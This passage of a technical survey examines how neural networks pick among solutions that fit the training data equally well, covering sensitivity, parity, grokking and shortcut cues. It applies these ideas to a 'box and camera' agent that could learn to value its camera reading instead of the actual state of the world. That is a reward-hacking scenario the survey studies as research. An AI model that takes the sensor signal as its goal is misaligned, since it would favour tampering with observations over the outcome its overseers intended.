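The preferred level of complexity also affects what trained networks learn. In one task, the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum is divided by 10, 7 or 4. With a smaller divisor, the label switches more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved only the version with 10, and on the other two they fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other units solved all three versions once the researchers tuned a constant that shifts the preferred complexity, and the harder versions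 needed a larger constant. But some types of unit failed at every setting, so matching the target's complexity helps but isn't enough. In another experiment, changing the constant affected which of two matching cues a network relied on, which a later section covers.

### Average sensitivity

For inputs made of bits, researchers usually measure smoothness by sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function f at an input x, written s(f, x), is the number of bits in x that would change the output if flipped one at a time. Averaging over all 2^n inputs of length n gives the average sensitivity:

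as(f) = (1/2^n) Σ s(f, x)

The average sensitivity of a Boolean function with n input bits ranges from 0, for a function that always gives the same output, to n, for one whose output changes whenever any single bit is flipped. A function chosen at random has an average sensitivity of about n/2.

The first of three example functions of 101 bits copies one of the bits. Its output changes exactly when that bit is flipped, so its average sensitivity is 1.

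Majority on 101 bits outputs 1 if more than half the bits are 1. Flipping one bit can change the output only when the input has 50 or 51 ones, which is the case for about 15.8% of inputs. For these inputs, flipping any of the 51 bits in the majority changes the output. The average sensitivity is therefore 2 × 51 × C(101, 51) / 2^101, or about 8.04, where C(101, 51) is the number of ways to choose 51 bits out of 101.

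Parity, which depends on whether the number of ones is odd, changes with every flip, so its average sensitivity is 101.

All three have very short programs. Copying returns one bit, majority counts the ones and compares the total with 50, and parity keeps a single bit in memory and flips it whenever it reads a 1. Parity's program could well be shorter than majority's, since it doesn't need to count. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that parity has simple representations, valid for inputs of any length, in several formal systems that researchers use to describe what transformers can compute. So the three functions hardly differ in Kolmogorov complexity, but parity has the highest possible average sensitivity. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*,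 note that functions with low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity but that functions with low Kolmogorov complexity can have high sensitivity, and parity is a clear example.

Constant functions have the lowest sensitivity, and untrained networks favour functions that give the same output for most inputs. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that this tendency grows with the number of ReLU layers in infinitely wide networks. Training data with both high and low rewards rule out a constant function, so the useful comparison is among balanced functions, which output 1 for half of all inputs.

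Among balanced functions, those that copy one bit or its opposite have the lowest possible average sensitivity. If bits and outputs are written as +1 and −1, any function is a weighted sum of parities over different subsets of the bits. Hahn and Rofin use the fact that the function's average sensitivity is the sum of each squared weight times the size of its subset. The squared weights add up to 1. In a balanced function the empty subset has zero weight, so every subset with nonzero weight has at least one bit, and the average sensitivity is at least 1. It equals 1 only if all the weight is on single bits, and then only one bit can have nonzero weight, because a weighted sum of two or more bits would sometimes take values other than +1 and −1.

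### Formula size in small networks

*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies a type of network in which the natural measure of simplicity is the size of a logical formula. The network has two layers, and each weight in the first is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit checks one condition, such as "the first bit is 1 and the third is 0", and the output unit checks whether any of the conditions holds. The network is therefore equivalent to a formula made of "and" conditions joined by "or". Each nonzero weight in the first layer corresponds to one mention of a bit in this formula, so the smallest weight norm with which the network can compute a function equals the length of the function's shortest formula of this kind.

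The formula lengths below follow from this definition:

| Function of 101 bits | Average sensitivity | Mentions of a bit in the shortest formula |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one bit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 8.04 | about 10^31 |
| Parity | 101 | about 1.3 × 10^32 |

Formula length gives the same order as sensitivity but puts majority close to parity, because this kind of formula has to list every set of 51 bits that could form a majority.

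Mingard's thesis gives results for very small versions of these networks. With four inputs, 100 million random draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Functions with short formulas were much more common, although parities of a few bits were rarer than other functions with formulas of the same length. Weight decay strengthens the bias by multiplying the probability of each function that fits the training data by roughly e^(−λK), where K is the formula length and λ is the decay strength. When the target was the parity of four out of seven inputs, weight decay led the network to the shortest possible formula, which has eight conditions. Mingard trained these networks mostly by a form of random sampling, so the results are weaker evidence about gradient descent.

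### Evidence from transformers

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one item at a time. When they drew the weights uniformly from a wide range, transformers computed much less sensitive functions than LSTMs did. With the starting weights that developers normally use, both had low sensitivity and the gap was smaller.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 random bits with random labels. The sensitivity of both rose gradually during training, but by the time they had fit every label, transformers had learned less sensitive functions than LSTMs. Since the labels were random, nothing in the data favoured a smooth solution. When the task was the parity of four of the 40 bits, transformers predicted new examples almost perfectly, even with up to 20% of the training labels wrong, while LSTMs memorised the training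 examples and did no better than chance on new ones. LSTMs succeeded on the parity of all 40 bits, which transformers struggled to learn.

Hahn and Rofin explain why transformers have this bias. An attention layer takes a weighted average over all positions, so in a long input a single bit typically moves the average by only about 1/n. If many different bits must each be able to change the answer, layer normalisation has to magnify these tiny differences enormously, and a slight change to the weights then disrupts the output. They prove that when a transformer gives yes-or-no outputs on very long inputs, a tiny random change to its weights alters the output by an average squared amount of at least about as(f)/n, the function's average sensitivity divided by the input length. This ratio is always 1 for parity. For majority and for copying one bit, it falls towards zero as inputs get longer,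 so the theorem puts no such restriction on them. The result also implies that highly sensitive functions take up very little parameter volume, so the volume view partly explains the bias towards low sensitivity. A later section covers how this affects training on parity.

Written reasoning weakens the effect. If a transformer writes down the running parity after each bit, it only has to combine the next bit with its last result. Each step then has low sensitivity, even though the whole task has high sensitivity.

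Average sensitivity can hide important differences in how sensitivity varies from input to input, which Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) examine in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They prove that, once inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights almost certainly has some inputs where no single bit flip changes the output. Parity has no such inputs, and neither does copying one bit, because flipping that bit always changes the output. Both functions therefore take up no parameter volume in the limit of long inputs. Majority has many such inputs, about 84% of the total with 101 bits, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that its volume stays above zero. That would reverse the ranking by average sensitivity, which treats copying as simpler than majority. However, they found that transformers reliably learn both at moderate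 lengths, and the theorem doesn't give the input length at which copying becomes a problem.

*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a choice between reward hypotheses. The researchers trained transformers on bit strings with random errors, using labels computed from the correct strings. They chose the target so that another, much less sensitive function predicted the labels about equally well. The transformers moved towards the less sensitive function. When the researchers added a term to the loss that penalised low sensitivity, the transformers learned the target instead, but only within a narrow range of penalty strengths. This is good evidence that the bias towards low sensitivity determined the outcome. The penalty generally didn't help on a different target, where the less sensitive function fit the noisy data much better.

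It is less clear how far this extends to real tasks. On two sets of film reviews, Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find that trained transformers consistently had lower sensitivity than LSTMs. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity is hard to extend to functions with continuous values and describes language models poorly. For example, average sensitivity treats every position alike, but the first and last tokens consistently influence a language model's output the most.

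### What low sensitivity implies for the box and the camera

In the simplified example with two binary inputs, four functions fit the training data: copy the box, copy the camera, output 1 only if both are 1, and output 1 if either is. All four have an average sensitivity of 1, so a preference for low average sensitivity doesn't favour any of them over the others.

The two hypotheses differ in sensitivity if the agent has to infer the state of the world from several cues. Suppose one input gives the camera's reading and five others each give separate evidence about the box. The signal hypothesis copies the reading, so its average sensitivity is 1. If the world-state hypothesis takes the majority of the five cues, its average sensitivity is 1.875. Low sensitivity then favours the signal hypothesis, and so does formula length, at 1 against 30. The advantage may be small, because in Mingard's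 networks weight decay with a strength of 0.01 would turn a length difference of 29 into extra odds of only about 1.3 to 1. For very long inputs, Kövér and colleagues' theorem instead favours the world-state hypothesis, since a majority of many cues is stable in most situations and a copied reading never is.

The comparison also assumes that rewards are either high or low. If they can take any value, averaging is smoother than copying. Hahn and Rofin's definition covers such functions by squaring each change in the output, which gives the mean of n inputs a sensitivity of 1/n and a copy of one input a sensitivity of 1. The mean of the reading and the five cues fits every ordinary day exactly, because all six agree. If someone holds up the paper, so that the reading is 1 while the cues still indicate 0.45, the mean predicts a reward of about 0.54. A network that learned this function would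 have learned neither of the two hypotheses.

The signal hypothesis can also lose its advantage if the agent has to decode the reading from pixels. On a seven-bar digit display, switching off one bar can turn an 8 into a 0, a 6 or a 9. A function that reads the display is therefore very sensitive to those few bars, while one that judges the state of the world from the general look of a scene might hardly change when any small part of the picture does.

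The world-state hypothesis improves further if the network already represents the number on the box as a single internal feature, because predicting reward then means copying that feature, which is no more sensitive than copying the reading. Sensitivity depends on how the inputs are encoded, much as program length depends on the choice of universal computer. Suppose we replace the 101 bits with their running parities, so that the tenth new bit gives the parity of the first ten old ones. The parity of all the old bits is then the last new bit, so its sensitivity drops from 101 to 1. Copying the tenth old bit now means comparing two new bits, which raises its sensitivity from 1 to 2. A program of a few lines can convert between the encodings, so program lengths barely change. A network's early layers also recode its inputs, so the sensitivity of a reward hypothesis depends on which layer's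 features we count as the inputs.

Hahn and Rofin show that the shape of the training loss limits a function's sensitivity even on inputs outside the training set, but their argument averages over randomly chosen training sets, and the agent's record is not random in this sense. The record never includes the situation produced by flipping the camera's bit but not the box's, so the training loss doesn't directly penalise sensitivity there.

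## The view that training finds what gradient descent can reach

Program length, parameter volume, circuit size and sensitivity are properties of finished solutions. On another view, none of them can predict what a network learns, because gradient descent only makes small improvements to the current weights and never compares finished solutions. A solution is reachable if a series of these improvements leads to it from a typical starting point in a feasible number of steps. A solution that is simple by every other measure may still be unreachable.

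Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob defended this view in 2024 in a discussion with Bushnaq, who had described deep learning as a low-compute approximation of Solomonoff induction. Vaintrob argued that networks prefer efficient solutions only locally, among small modifications of what they already compute, so a "learning story" must connect the final algorithm to a generic starting point. Hänni compared training to evolution, which has had difficulty producing wheels even though a wheel is a simple idea that people can arrive at by thinking.

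Bushnaq agreed that what training can find matters a great deal and called the original account a "0-th order toy story", but argued in its defence that a search made of local steps need not stay local over long periods, because what a learner already knows affects which problem it tries next. Vaintrob also conceded some points but still thinks the prior over weights is worth studying.

Vaintrob went further and said that the solution this prior favours can't be learned in any interesting real-world case. That seems too strong, given how closely gradient descent matched Bayesian sampling on some of the easy tasks described earlier. But the two clearly reach different solutions on at least one problem.

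### Why gradients reveal so little about parity

Suppose the inputs are d random bits and the target is the parity of some subset that the learner has to identify. A very short program can compute the answer from a list of the relevant bits. A suitable algorithm can also find that list easily. Each example gives one linear equation about which bits matter, and Gaussian elimination, a standard way to solve such equations, needs only about d examples and d³ steps (Kim and Suzuki, 2024, *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*).

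Gradient descent has much more trouble because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A network that computes the parity of nine of the ten relevant bits is right only half the time, no better than guessing, so its loss does not reflect how close it is to the solution.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a theorem. Keep the weights w fixed and let the target vary over a set of candidate functions H. The variance of the gradient across these targets is at most

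G(w)² / |H|

where |H| is the number of candidates and G(w) limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With d inputs there are 2^d parities, so the gradient is almost the same whichever one is the target. At 30 inputs, the part of the gradient that depends on the target typically has a size of at most G/32,768. At 100 inputs the figure is about G/10^15, which is usually too small for a computer to distinguish from rounding error.

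The theorem holds for any architecture whose output is differentiable with respect to its weights. It also requires the candidates to be uncorrelated, as parities are when all inputs are equally likely, and the loss to be the squared error or one of a common family of classification losses. To conclude that training fails, one must also assume that the learner receives each gradient with a tiny error. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' experiments, with around 30 inputs, a network large enough to represent every parity did no better than guessing.

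Parities of a few bits are easier to learn because there are fewer of them. There are only 91,390 ways to choose four bits from 40, so the bound on the gradient is much weaker. This fits Bhattamishra and colleagues' finding that transformers can learn such parities.

The theorem averages over targets, so it doesn't show that any particular parity is hard. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that particular parities are hard in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which can compute the parity of k bits exactly with k + 1 hidden units. Training started from normally distributed weights and added random noise at each step, with the aim of maximising the correlation between output and target. Unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in k, that correlation almost certainly stays below e^(−k/18).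 Because the constants in their theorem are large, it covers only parities of more than about 2,260 bits when there are 3,000 inputs, about as many hidden units, noise of unit size and a million steps. In practice, training fails on much smaller parities.

Whether gradient descent can reach a function, such as a parity, also depends on the starting weights and the data. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent on individual examples can learn parities from specially designed starting weights. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the gradients for the relevant bits become large when the inputs follow a suitable non-uniform distribution. Neither result shows that parities are learnable under ordinary conditions.

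A solution can be connected to the starting point by a downhill path and still be out of reach in any feasible amount of time. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network that combines its inputs step by step in a tree. The paper proves that whenever such a network can represent the target, a path leads from any imperfect setting of the weights to a lower loss without the loss ever rising on the way. Training therefore can't get stuck at a bad solution from which every small change makes things worse. For the parity of n bits, however, the loss is extremely flat around a halfway point, where moving a small distance r reduces it by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With 32 bits and a distance of 0.1, that is the constant times 10^(−17).

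### Intermediate steps that make parity learnable

The same parity can become easy if the target also gives the network something simpler to learn first. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared two targets on 30 inputs. With bits written as +1 and −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product, so the first target was

x₁x₂x₃…x₁₀

and the second was the "staircase"

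x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂x₃…x₁₀

The staircase target contains the single product as its last term, so a network has at least as much to learn from it. Yet the same five-layer network learned the staircase almost perfectly and made no progress on the single product alone.

The network learned the terms of the staircase in order. The term x₁ depends on one bit, which is easy to find from the gradient. Once the network can compute x₁, it needs only one more bit to compute x₁x₂, and so on. A search that adds one bit at a time considers at most 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 options, whereas there are about 30 million ways to choose ten bits out of 30. Abbe and colleagues proved that a certain type of network, trained one layer at a time, can learn any function of this kind efficiently. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) relaxes the requirement for two-layer networks, so that each new term may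 combine any bits from earlier terms but can add at most one new bit. By this rule x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ qualifies, but x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ doesn't because its second term adds two new bits.

Developers can also supply the steps themselves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several images, each showing a sloping line, and trained it to output whether the number of upward-sloping lines was odd or even. Training was much faster when the network also received a label for each line. Without those labels, the network stopped making progress when the task used more images.

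Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for chain of thought. Their transformer computes a parity by multiplying bits in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on. If training scores only the final answer, no method using slightly inaccurate gradients can solve the problem in a feasible number of steps. If training supplies the correct intermediate products and scores each one, a single gradient update is enough. The transformer's design makes learning much easier because a fixed component multiplies two bits, and training only has to find which two to combine at each step.

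### A preferred solution that training doesn't find

If training fails to find simple solutions, rewarding simplicity directly might help. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) designed a training objective for transformers that adds the number of bits needed to describe the network to the number needed to correct its predictions. They proved that, as the transformer is allowed to grow, the best possible value of such an objective comes within a constant of what the best program could achieve.

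They tested it on parity by training transformers on short strings and evaluating them on longer ones. They also built a solution by hand to see how the objective would score it.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the network | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on unfamiliar strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Standard | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
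| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built solution, whose description is about 3,200 times shorter, scores far better under the objective. But training from random weights reached a solution that fit the training data and barely beat guessing on other data. Shaw and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained a two-layer network just to copy its input. The weights had settled into one broad cluster, while a good solution needed several narrow ones. A different optimiser or a different form of the objective might avoid this.

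Musat's theorem does not establish whether training reaches the best solution. This experiment shows that training can miss a much better solution even when the objective strongly favours it.

### Grokking and circuit efficiency

Networks sometimes replace the first solution they learn. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then begins to answer new ones correctly. A common test is modular addition, where the network must give the remainder when a + b is divided by a number such as 113.

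*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to competition between two circuits, or mechanisms inside the network that produce answers. One memorises the answers, while the other, the general circuit, computes the sum. Both can fit the training data, but they differ in efficiency, meaning how confidently a circuit can give the right answer for a given weight norm. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The memorising circuit forms first, and weight decay then shifts weight to the general circuit as it develops, because the network can stay as confident with smaller weights. In a simple simulation, the network generalised from the start when both circuits were learned at the same speed, and the general circuit never took over when it was less efficient than the memorising one.

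The theory also predicts when the preference should reverse. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each additional example, while a general circuit does not, so memorising should be more efficient below some critical amount of data. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the same examples. As predicted, the networks went back to memorising and lost their ability to answer other questions. Near the critical amount, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with a mixture of the two circuits and middling accuracy.

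These experiments count against the strongest form of the reachability view. The networks had already reached the general solution, but training moved them away from it when another solution became more efficient. Training history determined what they learned first, but continued weight decay eventually overrode its effect.

The switch from memorising to generalising can take a long time. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic under 384 combinations of settings, and 297 of the 356 runs that finished had generalised within 150,000 steps. The delay after memorising ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000. Generalisation came about four times sooner when the data was doubled and about 1.6 times sooner when the weight decay was doubled. Kataria tracked the weights in 14 runs with a clear delay, and the weight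 norm fell in all of them, to a median of 42% of its value at memorisation.

With strong weight decay nearly every network generalised, but with the weakest setting fewer than 60% did. Kataria conjectures that below some critical strength, memorising is stable and training never leaves it. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a network that would have switched at step 200,000, after its run ended, looks the same as one that would never switch. Varma and colleagues found that the final accuracy of networks that went back to memorising didn't depend on the strength of weight decay, which suggests that weaker weight decay mainly slows the switch.

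*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes how, once a network fits its training data perfectly, weight decay moves it in the direction that reduces the norm fastest without spoiling the fit. This can't fully explain grokking, because *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked without weight decay while their norms rose, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reviews similar findings by other researchers. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking can happen without weight decay and suspect that gradient descent itself exerts a similar pressure. Musat adds that developers of large networks usually apply weight decay separately from the gradient of the loss, so we can't interpret it classically as a Bayesian prior over weights.

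### How much the result varies between runs

If the route training takes matters, small random differences early on could lead to different final solutions. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on a test of whether they could tell that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

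The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that copies that rely on grammar and copies that only match words lie in separate low-loss regions. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a similar pattern in speech recognition. Six training runs had error rates within 0.04 percentage points of one another on familiar recordings, but up to 8.57 points apart on recordings from another collection.

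*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes 270 small transformers trained on a problem much like the box and the camera. The networks had to classify strings of brackets, and two rules fit all the training data. One rule checks whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The other also checks that they nest properly, so it rejects a string like ")(". Every network classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but they followed different rules on strings where the two disagree.

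The outcome depended on the random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), the number of layers and weight decay. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule. Weight decay made counting more common in networks with one or three layers and nesting more common in two-layer networks, so neither rule was simpler for every network.

Variation between runs doesn't by itself contradict the volume view, because random draws from a fixed distribution would also vary. Li and colleagues have better evidence that training history matters. Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay judged unfamiliar strings only by whether the first bracket was an opening one. They couldn't have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues think the networks learned the rule early and later suppressed it only on the kinds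 of strings seen in training. Other one-layer networks seemed to pass through the same stage before settling on counting, and no one-layer network trained with weight decay kept the early rule.

Some runs never settle on one rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes language models that kept switching between two grammatical rules on unfamiliar sentences while their accuracy on familiar ones stayed steady. However, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in four copies of a language model trained from different seeds. Training may give quite consistent results where the data determine the answer and much less consistent results where they leave it open, as they do for the choice between the two reward hypotheses.

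### Which reward hypothesis the agent can build first

Neither reward hypothesis is hard to learn in the way parity is. Once a network represents the number on the box and the number the camera sees, it only has to copy one of them. On this view, which hypothesis training finds depends on when the network becomes able to represent each number and when it can tell them apart.

An agent that learns from camera images will probably learn to read the digits in the picture first. It then has a single feature for "the number", which ordinarily matches both the box and the camera image. The agent learns to predict reward from this feature, and its errors disappear. It may later learn from other tasks that objects still exist when something blocks the view, and begin to represent the box's number separately. But its reward predictions are already correct, so training does not push it to use the new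 feature. If the old feature still tracks whatever digits are in view, the agent has learned the signal hypothesis without ever comparing it with the world-state hypothesis. An agent that learns to simulate the box before it learns about its own camera could end up with the world-state hypothesis in the same way.

A very small model makes this precise. Suppose the agent predicts

reward = w_b × (number on the box) + w_c × (number the camera sees)

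On ordinary days the two numbers are equal, so both weights get the same gradient, and training can change their sum but not their difference. If w_c has already reached 1 by the time the agent can represent the box's number, and w_b starts at 0, then w_b stays at 0 however many ordinary days follow.

Weight decay changes the result by shrinking the difference between the weights. With a step size of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.1, the difference halves about every 6,900 steps. Both weights approach one half, which gives the smallest norm for a sum of 1. If someone then holds up the paper while the box displays 0.45, the agent predicts a reward of about 0.73, which matches neither hypothesis. If the network represents the box's number three times as strongly as the camera's, the smallest-norm solution gives the box's number 90% of the influence, and the prediction is about 0.51. In a real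 network, which has many layers, the less efficient circuit may disappear completely or survive in a weaker form, as Varma and colleagues' simulation shows.

For later training to replace the first hypothesis, several things would have to be true:

- Some pressure must remain after the agent predicts every reward correctly, whether from weight decay, from gradient descent itself or from new kinds of data.
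- That pressure must favour the other hypothesis. In grokking, more examples make memorising less efficient, but both reward hypotheses fit any number of ordinary days without extra weights. More ordinary days therefore can't tip the balance as they do in grokking, so one hypothesis would have to be more efficient from the start.
- The agent must be able to build the other hypothesis gradually. Ordinary rewards never require it to notice a paper in front of the lens, so other tasks would have to teach it that.
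- Training must continue for long enough, and it must remove the old hypothesis in unusual situations as well as familiar ones. Otherwise, the old hypothesis could still control what the agent does when the paper appears, like the leftover bracket rule.

New reward data could replace the world-state hypothesis much more easily than the signal hypothesis. The reward depends on what the camera records, so even a few days with the paper in view would push an agent from the world-state hypothesis towards the signal hypothesis, and no later reward would push it back.

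## What networks learn when two cues agree throughout training

The most direct evidence about which reward hypothesis a network will learn comes from experiments where two cues, such as an object's colour and its shape, both give the right answer throughout training. Researchers then test the network on examples where the cues disagree, as the box and the camera do when somebody holds up the paper. The network's answers show which cue it learned to use.

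*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) arranges images in a grid with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. Networks are trained only on the diagonal, where each colour always appears with the same shape, and tested on the whole grid. With three colours and three shapes, the answer of a network that relies only on colour matches the colour in every test image and the shape in a third of them.

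In their images of simple objects, size and orientation also matched the label. A basic feed-forward network and a transformer relied almost entirely on colour, and their accuracy on every other cue was no better than chance. A residual network also relied mostly on colour but made some use of the other cues. The ranking changed little over ten random starts. On photographs of faces, networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age.

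Scimeca and colleagues also found that weight settings that use the preferred cue filled a far larger volume of parameter space, and that preferred cues had lower estimated Kolmogorov complexity. These results support both the volume view and the short-program view. But colour is also easier to extract from an image, since any pixel of the object reveals it, whereas shape depends on the arrangement of many pixels. The experiment can't show which of these properties matters.

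### A simple cue against many complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on inputs of 50 numbers, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One was a linear cue, positive for one class and negative for the other. The other 49 were "slab" cues, whose values fell into five regions alternating between the classes, so a rule based on a single slab cue needs four boundaries rather than one.

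To find out which cues a network used, the researchers shuffled a cue's values among the test examples. They then scored the network on how well it still ranked one class above the other, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the linear cue reduced the score to 0.5, while shuffling all the slab cues left it at 1.0. The result was the same with 249 slab cues. When the researchers removed the linear cue, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the slab cues. Likewise, when each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, four standard image networks ignored the photograph completely, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

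Every view of simplicity can explain these results. A rule with one boundary has a shorter program and a smaller circuit than a rule with four, its output changes less often, and gradient descent finds it sooner. A variant with a less reliable linear cue is more informative. The linear cue carried no information in a tenth of the examples, so it could predict at most 95% of labels, while each slab cue (now with seven regions) still predicted all of them. The networks relied on the linear cue anyway and scored about 95% on new examples. They got between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples right, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions.

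This result is hard to explain by program length. With 10,000 training examples, the linear rule leaves about 1,000 labels undetermined, which take about 1,000 bits to record. A slab rule determines every label with six boundaries, or about 120 bits at 20 bits each, so a learner looking for the shortest description of the data would use a slab cue. The result fits the reachability view better, because the linear cue reduces the loss from the start and the network can then memorise exceptions one at a time.

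Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a similar trade-off. Their inputs had 32 bits, with 16 carrying a cue that a single layer could extract and 16 carrying a parity cue. The parity cue was right 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue was right only 80% of the time. Using the parity cue instead of the easy one would save about 65 bits in recording the 256 training labels. Specifying which of its 16 bits matter takes at most 16 bits, so a preference for short programs should again have favoured the parity cue.

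Their image experiments suggest that how easily a cue can be recovered before training is a better predictor of whether a network will use it. They measured how accurately a linear readout could recover each property of an image from the upper layers of an untrained network. Colour was easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. When two of these properties matched throughout training, the trained network mainly represented the one that had been easier to recover. In some cases the other became harder to recover than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. An agent that learns the signal hypothesis might therefore lose some of its representation of the box's number, unless other tasks require that number.

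### How easily a network can extract a cue

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity (how often it agrees with the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They built inputs from two cues and made one of them more available by multiplying it by a constant, which adds no information about the label. When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, such as a factor of 64, they relied on it too much even when it was right only 85% of the time. Adding layers strengthened this bias.

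They also analysed very wide networks with two layers, using an approximation for ReLU units. They proved that availability creates no bias if the units are linear. A ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the amplification and μ is the distance from the midpoint between the classes to either class's average, in standard deviations. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. By this formula, amplifying the less reliable cue by about 1.24 is enough to make the network more sensitive to it. The formula gives only the direction of the bias, which could be very small near that point.

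In images, a cue can become more available just by covering more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class, and found that a standard image network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. With photographs of birds, networks relied less on the background when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

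Program length can't easily account for this. A program that checks whether a number is positive is the same length whether or not someone has multiplied the number by 64, and the circuit has the same number of gates. The other views do better:

- **Parameter volume:** a network can use an amplified cue with smaller weights, and small errors in those weights matter less relative to the cue's size.
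- **Smoothness:** if a cue varies over a wider range, the output can change more gradually as the input changes.
- **Reachability:** the gradient for a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the weight on a cue amplified 64 times initially gets a gradient 64 times as large.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a shorter rule that agrees with the intended one on every training input. This definition is too narrow, because amplifying a cue can make a network favour one of two equally long rules. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) instead reports that networks first use whatever varies most in the raw data. In a dataset of coloured digits where colour usually matched the class, colour accounted for about 25% of the total variance.

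The network's design also affects which cue it uses. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues (2025) paired handwritten digits with photographs and found that ReLU networks relied mostly on the digits. They could shift the network towards either cue by changing only its activation function. This supports the view that architecture sets a preferred level of complexity, and shows that gradient descent doesn't always lead to the simpler cue. But the networks were still less accurate on the photographs than one trained on unambiguous photographs, so the course of training matters too.

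Availability is harder to measure in an existing dataset than to set in an artificial one. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a cue's measured availability rises with its predictivity, which is how often it agrees with the label. Researchers who want to separate the two therefore need to control how they build the cues.

### How one cue can stop a network from learning another

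A network may learn an available cue first, but that doesn't explain why it fails to learn the other one later. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) traces this failure to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Under this loss, each example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. When the network is guessing between two classes, p is 0.5. Once colour alone has raised p to 0.99, the example's influence is 50 times weaker, so little gradient remains for learning shape.

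They proved that, in a simplified wide network with weight decay, strengthening the stronger of two coupled features reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. In a small demonstration, a network had to learn a curved boundary to separate two classes of points. When they moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network stopped using the points' vertical position. Training for longer, adding weight decay or changing the optimiser did not make it learn the curved boundary.

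They replaced weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident. They tested this on coloured digits, where a digit's colour usually indicated the right class in training and the wrong one in the test. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still learned the colours, but it also learned the shapes.

This is weaker evidence about cues that agree throughout training than it seems. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched 80% of the labels in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, so relying on colour worked better during training. The researchers also tuned the penalty using the test conditions, which designers couldn't do if they didn't know how the cues would later disagree.

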